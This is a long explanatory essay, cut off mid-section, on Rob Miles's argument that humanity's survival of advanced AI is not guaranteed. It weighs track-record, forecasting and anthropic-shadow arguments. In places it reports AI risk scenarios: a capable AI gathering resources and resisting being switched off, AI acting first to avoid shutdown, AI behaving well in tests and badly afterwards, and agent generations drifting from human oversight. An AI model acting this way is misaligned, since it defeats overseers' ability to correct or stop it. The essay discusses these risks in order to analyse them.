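# Rob Miles's argument that nothing guarantees humanity will survive advanced AI

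## What Rob Miles argues

In his 2022 YouTube video "There's No Rule That Says We'll Make It", the British science communicator Rob Miles argues that nothing guarantees humanity will survive artificial intelligence. He is answering the common reassurance that humanity will survive AI because it has survived earlier technological dangers.

For more than a decade, Miles has explained AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. According to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles earned a computer science degree at the University of Nottingham and was partway through a PhD when he left in 2011 to concentrate on communication. He found his first audience on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and then started his own channels. Although the videos are fairly technical, some have close to a million views, according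 to the host of another podcast, Clearer Thinking.

The case behind the video's title has three points: nothing guarantees survival; our record of survival is a biased sample, because nobody would be left to look back if humanity had died out; and some dangers allow no second chance after a first failure. Miles restated the argument in a long 2025 conversation with Shapira, where he argued almost entirely for the first point. He mentioned a video about it on his second channel, evidently this one, and said he kept wondering whether to release it on his main channel. He did not mention the biased sample, and the lack of a second chance came up only when he discussed whether a clear warning would arrive in time.

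### Why superintelligence could be an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The worry is that such a system could achieve most of its goals even if humans resisted, while its developers had no reliable way to give it the right goals. Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, is hard partly because nobody writes a modern AI's goals line by line. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and that they do things nobody asked for. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it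 achieve the goal. Miles regards this as a fact about plans and goals in general, so he expects it to hold for any machine that plans.

He also thinks abilities far beyond human ones are possible. A large group of people can already do things that no individual can, and a group of the same size made up entirely of John von Neumanns could do more. His second reason is that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation. Culture changes so much faster than genes that if a less intelligent ancestor had been able to build one, it would have done so.

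Miles described to Shapira a route to catastrophe that begins with ordinary research. AI agents do more and more of the work of AI researchers, and the people supervising them understand less and less of it. The agents then find designs that work better than language models, so much of what developers had learned about steering language models no longer applies. Several generations later, very few humans understand the systems in any depth. Miles guesses that the systems would want an odd mixture of things that went along with high benchmark scores and good ratings from human evaluators. People similarly care little about reproductive fitness as such but care about many things that once promoted it. Aligning one generation would not guarantee that the next is aligned, because an AI would want its successor to share its goals but could fail to ensure this, just as its own makers might.

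Miles said he found it hard to know whether he thought this story was more likely than others or just more coherent. That caution is fair for any scenario with so many steps. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, started out sceptical and examined how AI could kill every human through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. One of its members wrote in Scientific American that this would be very hard, though not completely out of reach. The team examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. It also considered only extinction, while Miles also worries about futures in which people survive for a while but competition gradually removes their say in what happens.

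### Solvable, but perhaps not by us

Miles's central claim is that humanity can face problems harder than anything it is currently equipped to handle, because no law of nature matches the difficulty of its problems to its abilities. As he put it to Shapira, reality "doesn't grade on a curve". A teacher who grades on a curve adjusts the marks to the class, so some students in a weak class still pass, but nobody makes that adjustment for a species.

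Taken alone, this is close to a truism. The paper *Extinction of the human species* similarly observes that some potential catastrophes are so large that people could not at present avoid them or defend against them. Miles adds that a problem may be solvable in principle while the people facing it are not on track to solve it, and he thinks this is true of AI. He told Shapira that he considers the problem more tractable than does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long associated with Yudkowsky that has largely turned from technical work to policy. But he doubts whether "our civilization" is organised enough to do the work. He compared the feeling to a school group project in which one pupil realises that the team is not up to it. He also doesn't believe that some more competent group is handling things out of sight. He has sat in on some fairly high-level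 discussions and found the standard there only okay.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists several reasons to expect this sort of failure with extinction especially: people struggle to estimate the probability of rare or unprecedented events, policymakers seldom plan far beyond the current administration, and risk assessments rarely give any value to future generations. It concludes that extinction is not a problem to "expect to avoid by default". These general weaknesses do not show that people will fail in the case of AI, but they make it harder to assume that the response will grow to match the danger.

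Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had expressed the same idea before Miles's video in an essay called *Beyond the Reach of God*, published on 4 October 2008. He asks readers whether our world looks more like one where a God steps in once things get bad enough, or one where everything happens through physical law and nobody intervenes, however bad things get. Yudkowsky had come to think that one of his own errors came from a reluctance to accept that things could really go wrong, which he had never stated as a belief. Miles told Shapira that Yudkowsky influenced him a great deal, particularly at the start, but did not trace this argument to the essay.

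### Why the range runs from 10% to 90%

People who follow AI risk often share estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates also vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

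Miles told Shapira that anyone with an estimate below 10% or above 90% is overconfident, and that any number in between is plausibly defensible. The range is so wide mostly because of politics. He considers his technical views well informed and fairly stable, changing a little as new research appears, but his expectations about people vary with how much he has slept and whom he has been talking to. He is fairly confident that things turn out fine if humanity makes all the right choices, and that they do not if it ignores the problem completely. He does not know what people will do, or where the present half-measures would lead.

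A forecast of disaster can also change the risk by changing how people behave. The risk would fall if everybody believed it was 99%, because people would act on it, and rise if everybody believed it was negligible, because nobody would act. Any single figure therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how people will respond to such figures.

Shapira thinks Miles puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%, and introduced him as someone who privately thinks we are "probably headed toward catastrophe". Miles did not accept the word "doomed", which to him means facing a peril that nobody can escape. "I believe that this peril is very escapable," he said, but added that people still have to escape it. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a person can think a disaster is avoidable but will probably happen.

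### The skyscraper

Miles has another reason for not caring much about the exact number. He asked Shapira to imagine the engineers on a skyscraper project arguing over the odds that it will fall down and kill everyone inside. Some put the chance at 80%. Others call them doomers, say it is 2% or 3%, and argue that since nobody understands half the engineering details anyway, they may as well build it and find out. No one would let the project go ahead even at the lower figure. For a bridge or a new aircraft, he said, the only debate worth having is about how many nines follow the decimal point in a safety figure of 99 point something per cent. Each extra nine cuts the permitted risk by a factor of ten.

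Miles's standard is a positive case for safety. Builders need a model that predicts the structure will stand, and they must have carefully checked its assumptions and logic. Some risk always remains because the model may be wrong, but nearly all of the risk should come from that possibility. Miles sees no such case for superintelligence. He thinks the arguments that it will go badly are decent, while the arguments that it will go well are weak and informal. For the same reason, he likes the one-sentence statement that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and hundreds of others signed in May 2023. The statement, quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people can agree with it without settling on a probability.

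Miles's low opinion of the opposing arguments should be discounted somewhat. Shapira shares most of his views and said during the interview that they were preaching to the choir. Miles was uneasy about this himself, and remarked that in many disputes each side says the other has no arguments.

The bridge comparison also has weaknesses. Engineers can promise very high reliability for a bridge because they have learned from many earlier bridges. Nobody could have met that standard for the first of anything, and a society that always insisted on it would have built very little. Miles avoids part of this difficulty by asking for the standard only where a failure could kill everyone. For image generators and most other narrow AI, he accepts the harms because the benefits tend to outweigh them. But he does not say how small a risk would be acceptable. When Shapira suggested that most people could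 ignore a one in 10,000 chance, Miles answered that he did not know where to draw the line, or what standard engineers use for bridges.

A developer can also abandon a dangerous skyscraper and leave an empty plot, but an AI company that stops may only let a rival take the lead. Miles answers that everyone should stop together. He would support an enforced international ban on frontier work towards general AI if it came with a clear criterion for lifting it, though he is not hopeful about getting a usable one.

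### The argument in steps

Miles has never laid the argument out formally in the interview, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing matches the difficulty of the problems humanity meets to humanity's ability to solve them.
2. Superintelligence would pose such a problem, and a failure to solve it could be an existential catastrophe.
3. Even if a solution exists in principle, people have to find it and apply it in time.
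4. Nothing ensures that they will.
5. Therefore humanity's survival is not assured.

Miles's conclusion is modest, and it is hard to reject without rejecting the claim that superintelligence could be catastrophic at all. It is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe, so a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand can accept every step of the argument.

The stronger conclusion, that disaster is likely, needs a premise that does not appear in the list: people will probably respond badly, and a bad response will probably end in disaster. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let *r* be the chance that humanity responds adequately, *a* the chance of disaster if it does, and *b* the chance of disaster if it does not. Then

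P(disaster) = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 2% and *b* is 90%, in line with Miles's view that the right choices make people safe and neglect does not. If *r* is 95%, the risk is about 6%. If *r* is 50%, it is 46%, and if *r* is 10%, it is 81%. The technical assumptions are the same in all three cases, so someone could agree with Miles about everything he claims to understand well and still arrive at a much lower risk by having more faith in people.

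The skyscraper comparison gives a reason to act without the stronger conclusion. A skyscraper with a 6% risk should not be built, and Miles said that any AI risk above a fraction of a percent already makes this the most important problem there is. That argument requires the risk to exceed some such threshold. The lack of a guarantee alone does not show that it does, since nothing guarantees survival against asteroids either.

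So an optimist can concede that no rule protects humanity and still argue from experience that *r* is high, or that *b* is much lower than Miles supposes. Miles conceded to Shapira that most people who have been nervous about a new technology do seem to have been wrong, but he calls that "just a pattern".

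## The case that past success is a guide

The track-record argument is that humanity will survive a new danger because it survived earlier ones. Miles's phrase "just a pattern" fits versions that only count the inventions that turned out all right. Better versions also explain how people survived. If that explanation is right and carries over to AI, past survival wasn't only luck and is some evidence that humanity will survive AI too.

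### How people got earlier technologies under control

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published in July 2023, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that the best reason to think people can manage the risks "is that we have done it before". He gave the example of cars, which governments regulated with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drunk-driving laws rather than banning them after the first crash.

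Gates opens by asking what happens if a future AI decides it no longer needs humans, and calls the question fair. But according to WRAL TechWire's *Musk announces new AI company* (2023), the essay concentrates on risks that already exist or soon will, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses and biased answers. The comparison with cars is reasonable for those risks, but it does much less to answer his opening question.

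Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a far more detailed account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, companies building products with them, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They think most harms and benefits come from use, so society has time to adapt even if the laboratories move fast. Electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

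Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer tools can fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

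Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of friction to catch misaligned AI as well. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. When a failure gets through, institutions respond, as regulators did with new curbs on trading after the 2010 stock market "flash crash". They see AI that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards as an engineering problem, and say developers can use other AI to detect it. The reply to Miles depends heavily on such detection, and on whether failures with advanced AI would be gradual enough for anyone to catch.

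Since nobody can foresee every failure, they focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. On their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast this with "the false comfort of prediction". Their best example, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is computer security. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, build sturdier browsers and operating systems, and patch software faster, without restricting access to computers. Free programs that find flaws on a scale no human can match have existed for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

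The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied much of the theory in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He attacked the rule that nobody may try something new without first proving it harmless. He argued that people mostly learn which new things are dangerous by using them, so the rule keeps them from getting the knowledge they need to satisfy it. An innovation often brings both a danger and a protection, and a ban loses the protection too. Trials also add to a society's wealth and general knowledge, which help against unforeseen dangers. Wildavsky still accepted planning ahead where people can predict a danger well and know a remedy that works.

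Miles's skyscraper standard is close to the rule Wildavsky opposed. But Wildavsky's argument depends on society surviving its errors and learning from them, and Miles applies his standard only where society may not survive.

### Which past cases count

Estimating a probability from this history requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is to turn out well. Car insurers have an excellent one in past accidents. AI has several candidates, and they give different answers. One is general-purpose technologies, including electricity and the internet, all of which humanity has survived so far. Another is encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, which have often gone very badly for the weaker side. AI could belong to either class, depending on what it turns out to be, and counting more cases within a class doesn't help determine which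 one fits.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, so they refuse to put a probability on it. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. So the most careful version of the optimistic view does not include the claim that past success makes the risk low.

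Narayanan and Kapoor do use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades, and they infer that AI will too. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and they say they do not know what comes after the period they describe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible can accept nearly everything they write about the next few decades and still share Miles's worry about what follows.

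Narayanan and Kapoor also concede a good deal in their 2026 essay, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They grant that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They recall that in the early days of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down major e-commerce sites, and they do not expect the AI transition to be "smooth by default". Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the government's record on resilience underwhelming.

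### What forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the most systematic attempt to quantify the disagreement. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of it with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

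Participants worked alone and in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, and offered prizes for good written reasons. Rose Hadshar, in another write-up with the institute, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
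|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants who gave low figures thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They expected people to fight back and to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look risky. They also pointed out that people have a poor record of forecasting advanced AI.

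Participants who gave high figures answered that efficiency would tempt people to hand over those systems. They argued that an AI might use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, might act first to avoid being switched off, and might need to succeed only once. They also worried that safety research was falling behind and that people might get only a few attempts at alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that very few participants changed their minds, even with money on offer for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

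There are reasons to discount either side. Superforecasters have little record on technical subjects or on anything many decades away. They were better than the experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, and people who scored well on this tended to give lower risks, but Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

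Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that in a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The change in format should have less effect on people used to thinking in probabilities, though nobody had tested how much less.

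When the institute asked the superforecasters and the experts how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so despite their low estimate of the risk from AI.

### Progress came faster than expected

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI ability, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than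 the world got.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias in newer forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, it solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

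This weakens the superforecasters' case more than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument allows for sudden jumps in AI methods. Todd agrees with them that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. But AI use has also exceeded expectations. Most forecasters in one panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. There is still a gap between what AI can do and what it has changed, but it would be unwise to count on that gap taking decades to close.

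A forecaster can underestimate how soon a powerful system will arrive and still be right that it won't kill everyone. A survey after the tournament came close to testing this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own estimates, then, superforecasters should be several times more worried if progress is fast, but most of the disagreement remains when both groups assume the technology exists. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the scored questions and views on long-term risk, so accuracy didn't show which group to believe.

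### The millennium bug and the ozone layer

The Y2K bug shows why the reason for a past success matters. For decades, programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong on the day, and people now often remember Y2K as a fuss about nothing. Miles told Shapira the reverse: "It was nothing because there was big drama." People were alarmed, so they checked the software on critical systems and fixed it.

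Miles is probably right about many individual systems, since a program that cannot distinguish 2000 from 1900 will get some sums wrong. It is harder to say how much the whole effort achieved. The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 paper that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and organisations that prepared far less also had few serious problems. This comparison is appropriate but imperfect, because late starters could use corrected software that others had paid for, and some relied less on old computers. The repairs probably prevented real failures, but some of the work could probably have waited until something broke. Miles accepts that Y2K would not have been an existential disaster even without the repairs.

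Y2K is also poor evidence that we can muddle through, or get past a danger by improvising and correcting mistakes as they appear. Engineers knew the fault, the remedy and the exact deadline, so even Wildavsky would have recommended planning ahead.

The response to ozone depletion is a closer match for what the optimists describe. Scientists noticed that a product industry used worldwide was harmful, and governments corrected the mistake before the damage became overwhelming. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which they tightened repeatedly as the evidence improved.

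Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought humanity had escaped catastrophic ozone loss more through luck than wisdom. In his Nobel lecture he pointed out that bromine is about a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If the chemical industry had built its products on bromine instead, he thought, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

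Crutzen's remark is a problem for the track-record argument. The same scientists and governments, equally willing to act, could have failed because of a fact of chemistry that nobody had considered when choosing the product. They had 13 years between the first warning and the treaty because chlorine happened to destroy ozone slowly enough.

### What false alarms can show

Some people make a cruder form of the track-record argument, reasoning that because people once panicked about something harmless, the panic about AI is also mistaken. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against this in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after someone online had compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee. One mistaken alarm shows only that alarms can be mistaken, which was already well known. Alexander compares the argument to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut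 are fish, AI must be a fish.

Alexander looks for a stronger version of the argument. The coffee story may be meant to remind people that most panics come to nothing, but that would require showing that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and he can list plenty of ignored warnings, including those about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The story may instead be one piece of evidence among many. Then it matters how the speaker found it, because a person looking for false alarms will always find one. Even a fairly chosen example would count for little beside direct evidence about AI. Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way when they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen.

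One reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that people who argue by analogy "at least need to use close analogies". The coffee analogy is too distant to help, but a run of failed warnings by the same people, using the same methods on similar technologies, would be a good reason to trust their next warning less. The poor record of AI forecasts that the tournament's sceptics cited is roughly this kind of evidence, though recent forecasts that were wrong have mostly underestimated progress.

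Another problem with counting false alarms is that a warning looks mistaken once people have averted the disaster. People then list Y2K alongside coffee as a false alarm, and so count a warning that worked as evidence against heeding warnings.

Miles's point that a risk rises when everybody believes it is negligible applies here too. If alarm helped produce past successes, people who conclude from them that things will work out anyway remove one of the causes of success. The inference is safe only for people who still act on the risk, as the programmers and atmospheric chemists did. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that their own remedy, defending schools, hospitals and power grids, is "not automatic" and takes investment and planning. In 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support.

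## What surviving so far can tell us

The track-record argument relies on humanity's survival so far. According to the argument behind Miles's video, this is a biased sample, because any species that can look back on its past has survived it, however dangerous it was.

We can only observe a past in which humanity survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, if a fishing net has six-inch holes, a catch of large fish is almost no evidence about the number of small fish in the pond. It is harder to decide whether past survival is equally uninformative, and the answer matters more for some dangers than for others.

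### The anthropic shadow

If 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during some long period, about 500 will have one. If a planet's inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, about 50 of those 500 planets will still be inhabited afterwards. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes about 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

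These probabilities come from the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, who had in mind an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. He called the probability of the catastrophe *P* and the probability that humanity survives it *Q*. A history with survivors either lacks the catastrophe, which has probability 1 − *P*, or includes it and people live through it, which has probability *PQ*. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain the catastrophe is therefore

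*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Dividing *P* by this share gives (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, which Ćirković called the overconfidence parameter. It is 5.5 in the example and grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, because survivors can never find an event in their past that nobody could survive.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. The shadow covers disasters so large and so recent that nobody could be here to find their traces. For example, geologists could never discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth within the last million years. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They recommended evidence that does not depend on what has happened to Earth, such as telescope surveys of asteroids. They were writing mainly about natural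 dangers, and noted that ancient history generally does little to help estimate the dangers people create.

### Why survival may still be evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He agrees that survivors could not have found a fatal eruption in their past. But he thinks what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could easily have had other evidence. To show this, he changes one detail of the fishing story. Suppose somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Its large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one.

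Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything about its history that Jill knows. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their views about volcanoes.

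Ćirković's arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find. A forecaster has to infer the chance from what survivors found. Suppose a geologist finds one eruption in 11 equal periods, knows that people survive only 10% of eruptions, and wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. If the geologist treats survival as given, the single eruption favours 1 in 2 by about 4 to 1, because survivors would typically find about one eruption if the chance were that high. But people are about 280 times more likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, survival and the single eruption favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

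That is exactly the result the geologist would get if eruptions were harmless. If people survive *k* eruptions in *n* periods, the probability of that history is

[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *P*ᵏ × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ.

Only the last factor involves survival, and it does not depend on *P*, so it cancels when the geologist compares values of *P*. Thomas thinks people who find a shadow have neglected a base rate, because they correct for the fact that survivors see few disasters but forget that surviving for so long was already evidence of a low risk.

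Thomas's argument assumes that someone who knows the chance of an eruption should expect it with that probability, just as with a coin. Some philosophers would dispute this. Some theories start from a person who doesn't yet know who they are. When that person finds out, they should give more weight to histories with fewer people. If an event affects how many people ever live, how strongly they expect it can then differ from its known chance. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on a theory of such a strange situation. That seems right, at least for cases as simple as these. A person who has survived a danger many times has learned something about it, though often not very much.

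### Eighty safe years

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If a danger that old poses the same risk each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of surviving all 80 years is (1 − annual risk)⁸⁰.

| Annual risk | Chance of 80 safe years |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% |

Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower risk by 92 to 20, or about 4.6 to 1, and they should now be 82% confident that the risk is 0.1%. If they take survival as given, as the strong version of the anthropic shadow requires, they learn nothing from it and stay at 50%.

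The person who learns from survival puts the chance of another 80 safe years at 79%, while the person who does not puts it at 56%. Even the higher figure leaves about a one in five chance of disaster. In the table, 80 safe years are almost as likely with a risk of 0.1% as with a risk of 0.001%, so surviving them is little help in distinguishing the two. Establishing that a risk is tiny takes a longer safe record.

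The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for people who know nothing about a danger except how long they have survived it. After *n* safe years, his rule of succession puts the chance that the next year is safe at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For 80 years that is 81/82, or nearly 99%. Each further safe year improves the odds slightly, so the chance of 80 more is

81/82 × 82/83 × ... × 160/161 = 81/161,

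which is about 50%. The anthropic shadow plays no part in this result, since Laplace's rule counts every safe year as evidence.

The rule overestimates most real dangers. It assumes that before the first year, every annual risk between 0% and 100% was equally likely, but few people would initially consider a 90% risk as plausible as a 1% risk. Someone who understands how a danger works can often justify a much lower estimate. But then their confidence comes largely from that understanding, which they should be able to explain.

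### Much longer records

Two groups of researchers have tried to bound natural risks while allowing for the selection effect. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to know how often cosmic disasters sterilise planets. Their hardest case was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet and survive.

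In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. If such disasters were common, few regions of space would last long enough for planets to form late and then develop life, so most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if disasters were common. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years, and with 95% confidence that they happen at most once per 2.5 billion years. Thomas later calculated that simply counting the universe's 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence gives a limit of once per 4.5 billion years by the same 95% standard. Avoiding the supposed bias therefore weakens the limit by less than a factor of two.

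In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate how high the annual extinction rate could be. If that rate is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

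Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked whether selection could have biased their results. A species may need a very long time to become able to date fossils, in which case every species that can do so will find a long past. They argued that if extinction rates were high, the species that reached this stage would mostly have reached it unusually fast, and would find a short past. In their simplest model, this bias could raise the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly scientific observers tend to emerge.

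The record stopped being informative only when they assumed that early observers were virtually impossible. They found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks they did not need to correct for selection at all. The estimate is roughly the same with or without the correction, so the conclusion that the natural extinction rate is low is fairly secure.

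Both groups of authors acknowledge that neither bound covers new technology. A 200,000-year record includes about 80 years with nuclear weapons and none with superintelligence. If something invented last year posed a 1% annual risk of human extinction, the record of the previous 200,000 years would look the same.

Particle accelerators are an exception because cosmic rays naturally cause comparable collisions. Some people feared that accelerator collisions could trigger vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom used their bound on the rate of natural catastrophes to put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion, assuming natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Superintelligence has no natural counterpart, so its risk can't be bounded in the same way.

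### Petrov and Arkhipov

People disagree about what the short record of nuclear weapons shows, but almost every account of it includes two Soviet officers. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic. According to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without orders from central command. In the popular story, which Nautilus repeats, American ships dropped depth charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Two senior officers thought they were under attack and wanted to fire their nuclear torpedo, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

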